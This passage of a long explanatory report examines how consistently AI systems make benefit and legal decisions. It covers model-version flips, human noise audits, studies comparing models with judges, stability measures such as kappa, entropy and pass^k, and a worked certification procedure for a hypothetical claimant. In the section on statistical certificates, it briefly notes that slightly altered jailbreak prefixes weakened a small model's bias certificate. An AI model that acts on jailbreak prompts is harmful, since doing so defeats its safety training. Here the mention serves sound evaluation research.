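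The method works best when the two models are about equally accurate. When Phi 1.5 replaced the much weaker Phi 1 on school mathematics, the method reduced negative flips by only 2 percent and lowered accuracy by three points. It may also pass on the old model's biases, a risk that Echterhoff and colleagues did not test. The method also requires access to the weights, so an agency that rents a closed model cannot use it. OpenAI is withdrawing the service that let customers fine-tune some of its models, and no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job after January 6, 2027.

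For a rule like good cause, somebody also has to decide which old answers were correct before training on them, and the agency may have no better evidence than its own past decisions. Training on those decisions would make the agency's practice more stable, but it would also preserve any mistakes in it.

### Is a changed decision a correction?

Suppose the old model refused Novak in November and the new one accepts her neighbor on identical facts in December. The new model is more accurate on average, but it may still be wrong in this case. In the example, it is right in 70 of the 120 changed decisions, or 58 percent, which is not much better than chance.

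Whether the December decision corrected an error depends on the agency's guidance. If the guidance accepts any hospital stay that covers the deadline, it did, and the agency should reopen Novak's claim without waiting for her to find out about the neighbor's. If the guidance requires only "good cause", both decisions may be reasonable, and Novak's complaint is about unequal treatment rather than error.

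An agency may be unable to reopen every old claim each time a vendor releases a model, but it could rerun its recent refusals on the new model and have a person read the ones that change. If 400 of the 1,000 claims were refusals, and changes were as common among them as among the other claims, the person would read 48 files. I think this is a reasonable amount of work to find people who wrongly lost their benefit, particularly as the agency would already have most of the results from testing the new model.

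The agency should be more careful when the new model would reject someone whom the old one accepted. She may have spent the money in good faith, and many legal systems limit when an authority can reclaim it. She may still lose the benefit when she applies to renew it, although neither her circumstances nor the rule has changed. An official should compare the two decisions before the agency sends the refusal.

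## Are AI systems less consistent than human decision-makers?

One language model with one fixed prompt usually decides more consistently than a group of people who each decide the same case. Much of this advantage comes from using a single decision-maker, since people differ from one another. In close cases, models often change their answers, and there are few good figures on how often an experienced official would do the same.

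### How much people disagree

In 2015, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 underwriters, who price insurance policies, at a large insurer, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, call this kind of exercise a noise audit. Many people judge the same problem separately, and the auditor compares their answers. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that the median gap between two people's figures, as a percentage of the average of the two, was 55 percent for underwriters and 43 percent for claims adjusters, who estimate payouts. At 55 percent, one underwriter might charge $7,250 for a policy and another $12,750. When Kahneman and colleagues asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected, the median answer was 10 percent.

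Disagreement can be even larger in asylum cases. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analyzed 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88 percent. If clerks assigned the claims at random, both judges received about the same mix of strong and weak claims, and would have disagreed on at least 83 percent of them if both had decided every claim.

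Such gaps still existed years later. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) found asylum denial rates from 1.3 to 91.6 percent among 50 judges in San Francisco over six years. Some judges have specialized caseloads, which could explain part of the difference.

Asylum statistics compare decisions on different cases, while noise audits often use short invented cases that busy professionals may not take seriously. Uhl and Pickett avoided both problems in *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2025) by using a Polish exam for future judges. The 232 candidates had six and a half hours to sentence the same defendant, based on a court file of over 100 pages, and their careers depended on how well they did.

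According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 percent of candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine. Two candidates picked at random would have chosen different types of punishment about 61 percent of the time. For one theft, some would have imposed a fine worth six Big Macs and others four months in prison. Experienced judges might agree more than exam candidates, but the asylum figures give little reason to expect it.

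### Between people and within one person

Kahneman and colleagues divide this noise into parts, which one model affects differently. The table applies them to late-reporting claims like Anna Novak's.

| Kind of noise | Example | If one model decides every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One official accepts 80 percent of excuses, another 40 percent | Disappears, because everyone faces the same strictness |
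| Stable pattern | One official is lenient about illness, another about family emergencies | Disappears, because everyone faces the same leanings |
| Occasion | An official refuses on Friday what she would have accepted on Monday | Remains, as repeat flips |

If each kind is measured as a standard deviation, they combine as

$$N_{\text{total}}^2=N_{\text{level}}^2+N_{\text{pattern}}^2+N_{\text{occasion}}^2$$

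Suppose a court's sentences have level noise of 2 years, pattern noise of 2 years and occasion noise of 1 year. The total noise is $\sqrt{4+4+1}=3$ years. Replacing the judges with a single model would remove the level and pattern noise, reducing the total to 1 year even if the model had as much occasion noise as each judge.

In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says that a machine will "churn out the same judgments so long as the algorithm doesn't change". That is true of a traditional scorecard but not of a language model.

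Occasion noise is hard to measure in people, because an official who sees the same file twice will probably remember her first decision. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology describes a survey that asked the same people to choose punishments for the same crimes a year apart. They rarely gave the same answers, and some changed their preferred prison term by several years, although the average barely changed. But the respondents were apparently members of the public, and some may have changed their minds over the year. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how often a trained official would reverse herself within a week.

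### GPT-5 and the car accident

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 an exercise that 61 US federal judges had already done. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result 100 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors.

The exercise concerned a lawsuit over a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska. Participants had to imagine they were judges in Wyoming or South Dakota and decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Wyoming's fairly rigid rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's looser standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute.

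The judges' answers had little visible connection with the law, since a coin toss would have been right half the time. If each judge had a 52 percent chance of choosing correctly, two judges would have disagreed on the same file about half the time. With only 61 judges, however, their true rate of correct answers could be from about 40 to 65 percent.

This was a very narrow test of judging, with one legal question and two possible answers. Nobody had to decide who caused the accident, which witness to believe or how much to award. Federal judges often have clerks who research technical questions like this one. The original experiment was also public before OpenAI trained GPT-5, so the model's training data may have included discussions of it.

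Like the original researchers, Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they accept that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. The judges followed the law more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, although the difference was not statistically significant.

An earlier study, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), tested which facts influence a decision rather than how often it is correct. The researchers gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in a previous experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent but not on sympathy, much as law students' had. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and no prompt that Posner and Saran tried made GPT-4o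 decide like the judges.

That result concerns bias more than noise. If sympathy influences every judge equally, they may all agree about each defendant but still treat two defendants differently for a legally irrelevant reason.

Some biases that affect human judgment also affect models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models for the "virtuous victim effect", the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. The effect was larger in the models than in people.

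### Less noise, more rigidity

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases where following a legal rule might conflict with justice. In six experiments totaling about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's, but the models were also much more rigid. People balanced law and justice, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

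The rigidity may partly explain the low noise. If a model gives a rule almost all the weight, a case that divides people isn't a close call for the model, so small random changes rarely affect its decision. But the agency's choice of instruction then matters a great deal. Such a model might refuse almost everyone whose excuse does not clearly fit the exception if it is told to enforce the 30-day deadline, but accept almost all of them if it is told to be fair. It could be very consistent across repeated runs under either instruction.

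Katz and Zamir also found that giving the models precedents had little effect, which seems to conflict with GPT-4o's strong response to precedent in *Judge AI*. The two studies used different tasks, and precedent may matter less when the prompt already states the rule clearly.

Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes similar rigidity in contract disputes. People sometimes waived their rights or shared a loss when the other side faced real hardship, while GPT-4o almost never shared a loss.

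### The average judge as a benchmark

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers used three styles of prompt, including one that gave examples and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did.

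Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the study measured accuracy by distance from the judges' average. All the models were closer to that average than the judges themselves were. The study argues that this puts them "closer to any plausible ground truth" and suggests that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves typically are, and still be less accurate. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years in the same case. Their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always imposes 5 years differs from it by only 1 year. But if the correct sentence is 9 years, the model is wrong by 4 years, and the judges are wrong by 3.4 years on average.

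The benchmark also favors a system that gives the usual sentence for a crime, whether or not it responds properly to the particular defendant. Two cases are too few to test whether it does. The finding of lower variation is more secure because it does not depend on the average being correct.

### The same model on harder cases

GPT-4o appeared to follow rules strictly in *Judge AI*, and Katz and Zamir included it among their low-noise models. But in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, its choice of winner changed at least once across 20 identical runs for 43 percent of the hard appeals.

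The difference between the cases probably explains much of this. In the accident exercise, following the law settled the outcome, at least under Wyoming's rule. In the appeals it did not, because both sides had good legal arguments and real judges had disagreed. A model that is extremely consistent when the law conflicts with sympathy can therefore still be inconsistent when it has to choose between legal arguments.

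Experiments with a fixed case text also leave out much of the variation in real files. Purushothama and colleagues found that models' verdicts on insurance disputes changed with the form of the question. Lawyers may add to this variation. Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* reports research from Maynooth University and University College Dublin in which the quality of legal arguments influenced every major model tested. Good advocates persuade human judges too, so a fair comparison would give people and models the same variety of wordings and arguments.

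Consistency also depends on how many models are in use. A national benefits agency can use one model for every claim, but customers of ten insurers may face ten different models, which would bring back level noise. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in Rizner's contract study was wider than the gap between the two Miami judges.

Different models sometimes agree more closely than this. *Comparing AI and Human Judges*, a Haifa pilot study using real court data, found that the models' sentences were consistent across repeated runs and with one another. Courts may have a fairly recognizable usual sentence for common crimes, whereas lawyers disagree about whether it is wrong to break a profitable contract. An agency can avoid differences between models by using only one, but it then risks repeating the same mistake in every case.

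### When judges depart from the rules

Posner and Saran doubt that more consistent decision-makers are necessarily better. In *Judge AI*, they call the judges' apparent weakness "actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad outcome. They also argue that GPT-4o probably performed worse than the judges because it decided like the students, who are presumably worse at judging than professionals. The US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton wrote that she and others found this argument funny.

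*Silicon Formalism* leaves the question open, although the judges look much worse in it. Posner returned to the comparison in an April 2026 lecture and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

This defense works better for some kinds of human variation than for others. A judge who is lenient because a rule would have a cruel result may be correcting a defect in the law. But the Polish candidates all read the same file about the same defendant, so differences between defendants can't explain why they disagreed. They may have had different philosophies of punishment, which Posner and Saran also see as valuable, but that diversity does little for a defendant who is randomly assigned the harshest judge.

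Removing the variation can have drawbacks too. In a response to *Refugee Roulette*, the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky warned against drastic remedies and argued that people have to live with some unequal justice, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. Katz and Zamir consider greater consistency generally desirable but also discuss its drawbacks.

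Posner said in the lecture that a person should decide close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." But sending close cases to officials reintroduces inconsistency between officials, in the cases where they are most likely to disagree.

In McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony recommends having several people judge a case independently and then combining their answers. This reduces noise in the same way as a majority vote over several runs of a model, but paying five officials to read a file costs far more than running a model five times.

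## How is decision stability measured?

Testers measure stability by giving a system the same cases several times and comparing the decisions. The result depends heavily on what they count. The table shows four invented claims, each decided ten times by a system that can accept an excuse, refuse it or ask for more evidence.

| Claim | Accept | Refuse | Ask for evidence | Runs that differ from the most common decision | Pairs of runs that differ |
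|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Novak | 6 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 53% |
| Second claimant | 6 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 62% |
| Third claimant | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| Fourth claimant | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

On average, 23 percent of a claim's runs differ from its most common decision, and 34 percent of its pairs of runs differ from each other. 75 percent of the claims have at least one flip. Published flip rates use all three measures. The share of pairs is the easiest to explain to a claimant, because it estimates the chance that a second run would have given her a different decision.

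An average can also hide very unstable cases. In Yagubyan's experiment with 50 runs per question, an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the same question. The median flip rate was only 4 percent for one judge model and 6 percent for the other, but more than a quarter of the questions had flip rates above 20 percent. An agency should therefore look at the flip rate of each case as well as the average.

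### When most claims get the same decision

Suppose an agency runs 1,000 claims twice. Each run approves 95 percent of them, and the two runs agree on 92 percent.

| | Second run approves | Second run refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run approves | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| First run refuses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Agreement of 92 percent sounds good, but the second run approves 40 of the 50 people whom the first run refused. Two systems that each approved a random 95 percent of claims would agree on $0.95^2+0.05^2$, or 90.5 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

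$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.92-0.905}{1-0.905}\approx 0.16$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how common each decision is. If each run approved half of the claims and the runs still agreed on 92 percent, kappa would be 0.84, although the same 8 percent of claims would get different decisions. If both runs approved every claim, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

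Raw agreement and kappa can rank results differently. Yagubyan's two judge models agreed on 76 percent of questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found less agreement between their prompt layouts, 67.6 percent, but a higher kappa of 0.55. An agency should report both measures, since raw agreement shows how many people are affected and kappa shows whether the system distinguishes between claims better than chance.

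### Entropy, pass^k and the worst wording

Entropy measures how widely a case's decisions are spread over repeated runs. If $p_i$ is the share of runs that reach decision $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 for a case that always gets the same decision and 1 for an even split between two decisions. Novak's claim scores 0.97. The second claim scores 1.37, because its minority runs are divided between refusing and asking for evidence. Entropy therefore helps an agency find the files on which its system is most uncertain, but a small number of runs tends to underestimate it. A decision with a 5 percent chance on each run has a 60 percent chance of not appearing in ten runs.

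For an agency that wants to know how often its system gets a case right every time, the usual measure is pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ runs succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service benchmark, introduced it. If $c$ of $n$ runs on a case were correct, the estimate for that case is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the tester averages this over all cases. For a case decided correctly in eight runs out of ten, the estimated chance of three correct decisions in a row is 56/120, or 47 percent. The formula assumes that earlier runs don't affect later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If an agent changes Novak's benefit record on the first run, the tester has to restore the record before the second.

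The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. That is useful to a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but Novak gets only one decision. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 percent of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6 percent. GPT-6 Astra was fifth in average success, at 58.3 percent, but second in pass^20, at 46.9 percent. Astra must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and usually failed on others, because an agent with a 58 percent chance on every task would almost never succeed 20 times in a row.

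Twenty runs per case can be expensive. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) presents a statistical model that estimated such measures from five runs per task, and its estimates closely followed the results of 80 runs.

Worst-case measures show how much an unlucky wording could worsen a model's performance. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied several kinds of harmless change to standard test questions and recorded the largest drop in accuracy within each kind. The largest drop from paraphrasing averaged 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. For typos and other changes to individual words, it averaged 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively.

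The wording with the lowest average accuracy may not be the worst one for Novak. Suppose a system is 90 percent accurate under each of three wordings. If it makes the same mistakes each time, it decides 90 percent of claims correctly under all three. If it makes mistakes on different claims each time, that share falls to 70 percent. An agency that cares about individual claimants should report the share of claims decided correctly under every wording, and say how many wordings it tried.

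### Flips that cancel

Comparing average accuracy before and after rewording misses changed decisions that cancel out, like those of Qwen-3.5-4B on contracts. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording as an agent's accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If a new wording corrects 15 decisions and makes 10 others wrong, the agent gets a perfect score even though 25 people got a different decision.

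Changing a request often corrects some answers and spoils others, and these effects can cancel out in an average score. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on questions about contracts, with three changes to the request, and found both effects in 22 of the 30 comparisons. A tester can avoid the problem by matching decisions case by case before calculating any average.

### Wording or chance?

A system may change its decision even when the text stays the same, so a tester has to compare how often decisions change between wordings with how often they change between repeated runs of the same wording.

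Suppose the system accepts Novak on 80 percent of runs when a caseworker describes her claim in full sentences, and on 40 percent when the file is in note form. Two runs on the full sentences differ 32 percent of the time, and two runs on the notes 48 percent, an average of 40 percent. One run on each wording gives different decisions 56 percent of the time, so the wording adds 16 points. In general, if the acceptance rates are $p$ and $q$, the difference between the two flip rates is

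$$\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

Because the difference in chances is squared, flip rates can understate a small but systematic effect. If note form lowered Novak's chance from 80 to 70 percent, it would add only one percentage point to the flip rate, but ten more people in every hundred like her would lose their benefit. So testers should also compare how often the system accepts claims under each wording.

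Verdict changes after small edits have to be compared with disagreement between identical runs separately for each model. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's pooled figures, small edits seemed to change verdicts little more often than chance. But GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 7.3 percent of posts after such edits, while its three identical runs disagreed on only 3.9 percent, so the edits probably did affect it. DeepSeek V3 changed its verdict on 8.2 percent after edits, but its identical runs disagreed on 13.4 percent.

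The same method works for software changes. *Exact on Paper* (2026) tested ways to speed up a model and compared the resulting flips with those caused by restarting the server or reordering the same requests. The two settings that saved the most time doubled the flip rate.

### Splitting the variation by source

A tester who varies the case, the model version, the wording and the run can estimate how much each contributes to the variation in decisions. The table gives invented acceptance rates over many runs.

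| Reason for late report | Old model, full sentences | Old model, notes | New model, full sentences | New model, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House fire on day 29 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital, days 10 to 33 (Novak) | 80% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital, days 10 to 12 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Forgot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If "accept" counts as 1 and "refuse" as 0, the total variance is 0.25. It divides as follows:

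| Source | How to calculate it | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Variance of the four claims' average acceptance rates | 0.170 | 68% |
| Version | Variance between the two models' averages on the same claim | 0.020 | 8% |
| Wording | Variance between the two wordings on the same claim and model | 0.005 | 2% |
| Run | What remains when claim, model and wording are all fixed | 0.055 | 22% |

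The 68 percent is mostly desirable, since a fire and a memory lapse should get different decisions. The other 32 percent is unwanted, except where a version change corrected a mistake. Even a small share of the variance can matter a great deal to a particular claimant. Wording contributes only 2 percent overall, but it halved Novak's chance of acceptance under the old model.

Tests have a limited number of runs, so some of the variation due to chance will look like an effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues report that harmless changes to a question explain up to half of the variance in whether a model answers correctly. Because they ran each version only once, they treat this estimate as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

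In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this kind of analysis, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each question is and separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes two reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged about 83 percent on both, so the average score does not distinguish them. The models answered each question about simple tables fairly consistently, but some of those questions were much harder than others. They were less consistent on each question about logical fallacies.

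The analysis also shows which extra tests are worth paying for. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the uncertainty of an average score. For one model version at one temperature, it simplifies to

$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}\times\text{wording}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}$$

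where $N$ is the number of cases, $V$ the number of wordings and $R$ the number of runs of each. The third term covers wordings that affect some cases more than others. If the agency tests only one wording, $V$ is 1, and the second term stays the same however many claims it adds.

In a safety test with three judge models, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the uncertainty, while variation between identical runs accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Judgments of individual items still varied a lot between runs, but these differences mostly averaged out over the whole test. They do not average out for Novak, who has only one claim.

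Unlike the other sources of variation, a change of model version affects everyone from that day on, because an agency normally uses one version at a time. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that AI systems recommend, warns that such drift can look like noise. To tell the two apart, a tester can run both versions in the same period and record which one made each decision.

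### How many cases are enough?

A tester compares two outputs in each case, such as those from two identical runs. If the true flip rate is 1 percent, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ independent cases is $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5 percent at $n=299$. A tester who sees no flips in 299 cases can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the flip rate is below 1 percent. The table shows how many cases the tester needs if some of them flip.

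| Flips found | Cases needed to support a rate below 5% | Cases needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

To support a flip rate below 0.1 percent, the tester needs 2,995 cases without a flip. A good system can also fail a small test. If the true flip rate is 0.5 percent, a 299-case test has a 78 percent chance of producing at least one flip.

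These figures apply to the agency's future claims only if the test cases are a random sample of similar claims. A test of 299 hospital stays, for example, provides little evidence about decisions on house fires. Keller and colleagues similarly distinguish accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them.

Rewording each of 30 claims ten times also gives 300 comparisons, but they are much weaker evidence than rewording 300 separate claims once each. Suppose one claim in 20 flips whenever someone rewords it, and the others never do. A random sample of 30 claims has a 21 percent chance of including none of the unstable ones, and further rewordings of those 30 will not reveal the instability. With 300 separate claims, the chance of including no unstable ones is less than one in a million. If none of the 30 claims flips, the tester can conclude only that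 fewer than about 10 percent of claims would flip under these rewordings.

Zhang and colleagues note that "repeats add observations, not independent contracts," so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole contracts, keeping all the answers about each contract together.

### Comparing two versions

When two versions have decided the same cases, McNemar's test can be used to check whether one is more accurate. It uses only the cases that one version got right and the other got wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, the new model corrected 70 decisions and introduced 50 errors. If the versions were equally accurate, each of these 120 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or an error. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 would then occur about 8 percent of the time. By the usual 5 percent standard, the agency has not shown that the new model is better.

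*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) uses a one-sided form of the test to detect whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. In one case, the test detected a drop of only 0.3 percentage points over about 20,000 questions. A test that ignored the pairing would have been much less sensitive, because it would have counted variation in question difficulty as noise.

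McNemar's test cannot show whether decisions are stable, because corrections and new mistakes cancel out in it too. Kübler and colleagues consider flips a poor sign of lost accuracy, and their results support this. Two compressed versions of a small Llama model flipped 8.7 and 9.0 percent of scores, but only the second had become measurably less accurate. Rerunning the original model flipped 1.3 percent. Accuracy is the right test for a developer who wants to know whether a model has become worse, but an agency also owes its claimants consistent treatment, so it needs the flip rate as well.

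An evaluator can use McNemar's test to check whether a new version of a system is stricter than the old one, even without knowing which decisions are correct. If 80 claims change from "accept" to "refuse" and 40 change the other way, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

One run of each version is often too few. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. With several runs, a tester can also look for partial improvements. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare how many tasks an agent solved in every run, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare how many times it solved each task. For an agent built on Kimi, clearer instructions significantly increased the number of successes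 per task, but not the number of tasks solved in every run.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which it was always right or always wrong. Removing these nearly halved the test but kept 86 to 89 percent of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. The shorter test lets an agency look for problems with less computation, but its flip rate will be higher than the rate on ordinary claims.

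### Testing without an answer key

A consistency test compares a system's decisions with one another, so it doesn't require a set of correct answers. An agency can test its system on old good-cause claims before its officials agree on how each one should have been decided. The agency still needs a lawyer to confirm that the versions of each claim are equivalent.

The direction in which decisions flip is informative even when nobody knows the right decision. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested whether judge models changed their verdicts on biased text when the text contained errors. It counted passages that a judge newly called biased separately from those it no longer called biased. A benefits agency could add typing errors to applications and count the flips in each direction. If the errors turned 30 acceptances into refusals and only five refusals into acceptances, people who type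 badly would be losing money, whatever the correct decisions were.

Where an answer key exists, the agency should report correctness alongside consistency, because the more consistent system can be the less accurate one. Zhang and colleagues asked Jev and Claude Sonnet 5 one question about each of 93 further contracts, repeating each question twelve times. Jev gave the same answer all twelve times for 84 contracts, and that answer was correct for 67 of them. Sonnet did so for 76 contracts and was correct for 70. Jev's consistent answers were therefore wrong 20 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for Sonnet's.

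How far an agency can trust a consistent answer also depends on the model's temperature setting. Pinhanez and colleagues found that a small Llama model gave at least nine matching answers out of ten on 53 percent of questions at a temperature of 0.3, and 81 percent of those answers were right. At a temperature of 1, which makes answers more random, it did so on 11 percent of questions, and 94 percent of those answers were right. Agreement at a higher temperature seems to be better evidence that an answer is correct, although the questions that still produce agreement may just be the easiest ones.

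## How could a system be certified as stable, and stay certified?

A certifier could test a system on representative cases and reworded versions of them, compare the results with pass marks fixed in advance, and repeat the test whenever the system changes. The certificate would cover one configuration, one kind of case and a stated range of wordings. No accredited scheme appears to offer such a certificate as of early December 2026, though most of the methods needed for one already exist.

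### A procedure for the benefit system

Suppose Anna Novak's agency wants to certify the system that decides whether late reporters had good cause. The agency first defines the decision as "accept" or "refuse", regardless of how the letter is worded, and limits the scope to written claims in English from people who reported up to six months late. Claims involving suspected fraud are outside that scope, so the certificate would give no assurance about them.

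The agency then builds a reference case set, a fixed collection of old claims that it will rerun in every test. Most claims are easy, so a random set would include few whose answers are likely to change. The agency runs 5,000 past claims ten times each on a different model and treats a claim as close if the answers differ. It puts all 500 close claims (10 percent) in the set, along with 500 clear ones drawn at random. If officials picked the claims by hand, the agency could not draw statistical conclusions from the results about the rest of its caseload.

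Next, a language model rewords each claim in a style that caseworkers use, such as notes or a third-person summary. People who know the rule have to check every rewording. If one turned "came home on day 33" into "was away for about a month", it would no longer be clear that Novak was in hospital when the deadline passed.

Even in mathematics, where meaning is exact, machine-written rewordings can change the meaning. *FormInv* (2026) cites a paraphrase stating that a number divides a sum exactly when it divides each part. That is false, since 3 divides 1 + 2 but neither 1 nor 2. When nine models checked 11 paraphrases known to be bad, they rejected about 87.5 percent on average. If the models made mistakes independently, at least six of the nine would reject a bad paraphrase 98 percent of the time. But models tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of models can't fully replace the officials.

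The agency sets its pass marks before anyone sees a result. It then runs each original file twice and its reworded version once, over several days. The pass marks and results below are invented.

| Test | Claims | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file, run again | 500 clear | At most 1 flip | 0 |
| Same file, run again | 500 close | At most 38 flips | 21 |
| New wording | 500 clear | At most 1 flip | 1 |
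| New wording | 500 close | At most 38 flips | 30 |
| A decisive fact changed | 200 clear | Decision changes in at least 190 | 194 |
| Compared with the agreed answer | 500 clear | At least 490 correct | 494 |

The system passes. The last two tests would catch a system that refused everyone, which would pass the first four.

The rewordings caused 31 flips in 1,000 claims, or 3.1 percent, but close claims are half of the reference set and only a tenth of the caseload. The estimated flip rate for the caseload is therefore

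$$0.9\times\frac{1}{500}+0.1\times\frac{30}{500}=0.78\%$$

If the agency decides 100,000 such claims a year, this kind of rewording would change about 780 decisions, 600 of them on close claims.

From then on, the agency logs what it would need to rerun each decision: the full prompt (including any documents the software looked up), the model snapshot, the settings, the software version, the raw output and any later processing. It also monitors the system in use and retests it after changes.

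### Statistical certificates

These pass marks and the earlier sample sizes both use a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If a tester draws $n$ cases independently from a stated distribution and $k$ of them flip, the upper limit on the true flip rate is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer flips would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

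For 30 flips in 500 close claims, the limit is about 8 percent. The agency set the pass mark at 38 flips because that would put the limit just under 10 percent.

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to bias. Its framework, LLMCert-B, takes a set of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, puts the same random prefix before each, and has a program check whether the model's answers show bias. The certificate gives lower and upper limits on the probability of unbiased answers. An agency could adapt this to flips by using prompts that differ only in wording.

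Each certificate used 50 samples and had 95 percent confidence. With so few samples, even a perfect score shows only that at least 93 percent of answers are unbiased.

The limits also depend heavily on the distribution. For Vicuna-7B, a small open model, they averaged 93 to 100 percent when the prefixes were random tokens, but 73 to 89 percent when the prefixes were slightly altered versions of a jailbreak, a text designed to defeat a model's safety training. A certificate therefore means little unless it specifies its distribution. It also describes average behavior over that distribution, so it cannot rule out that one particular wording would always get Novak refused.

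Later work has used prompts closer to ordinary documents. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, sampled prompts with synonyms and distracting text, and found weaknesses caused by this everyday noise. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, developed a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. An auditor could use these descriptions to see exactly what the tester sampled.

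The method can still mislead if the rewordings are poor. If the drafting model only swaps a few synonyms, the agency will get a low flip rate that is correct for those rewordings but irrelevant to caseworkers' notes. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) warns of this problem. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which covers tests scored by judge models, similarly cautions that its certificates hold only relative to the human labels used to calibrate the judge, including any bias in those labels.

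### Formal certificates

A formal robustness certificate guarantees the same decision for every input within a defined distance of the original. For Novak, that might mean every text that differs from her file in at most two words.

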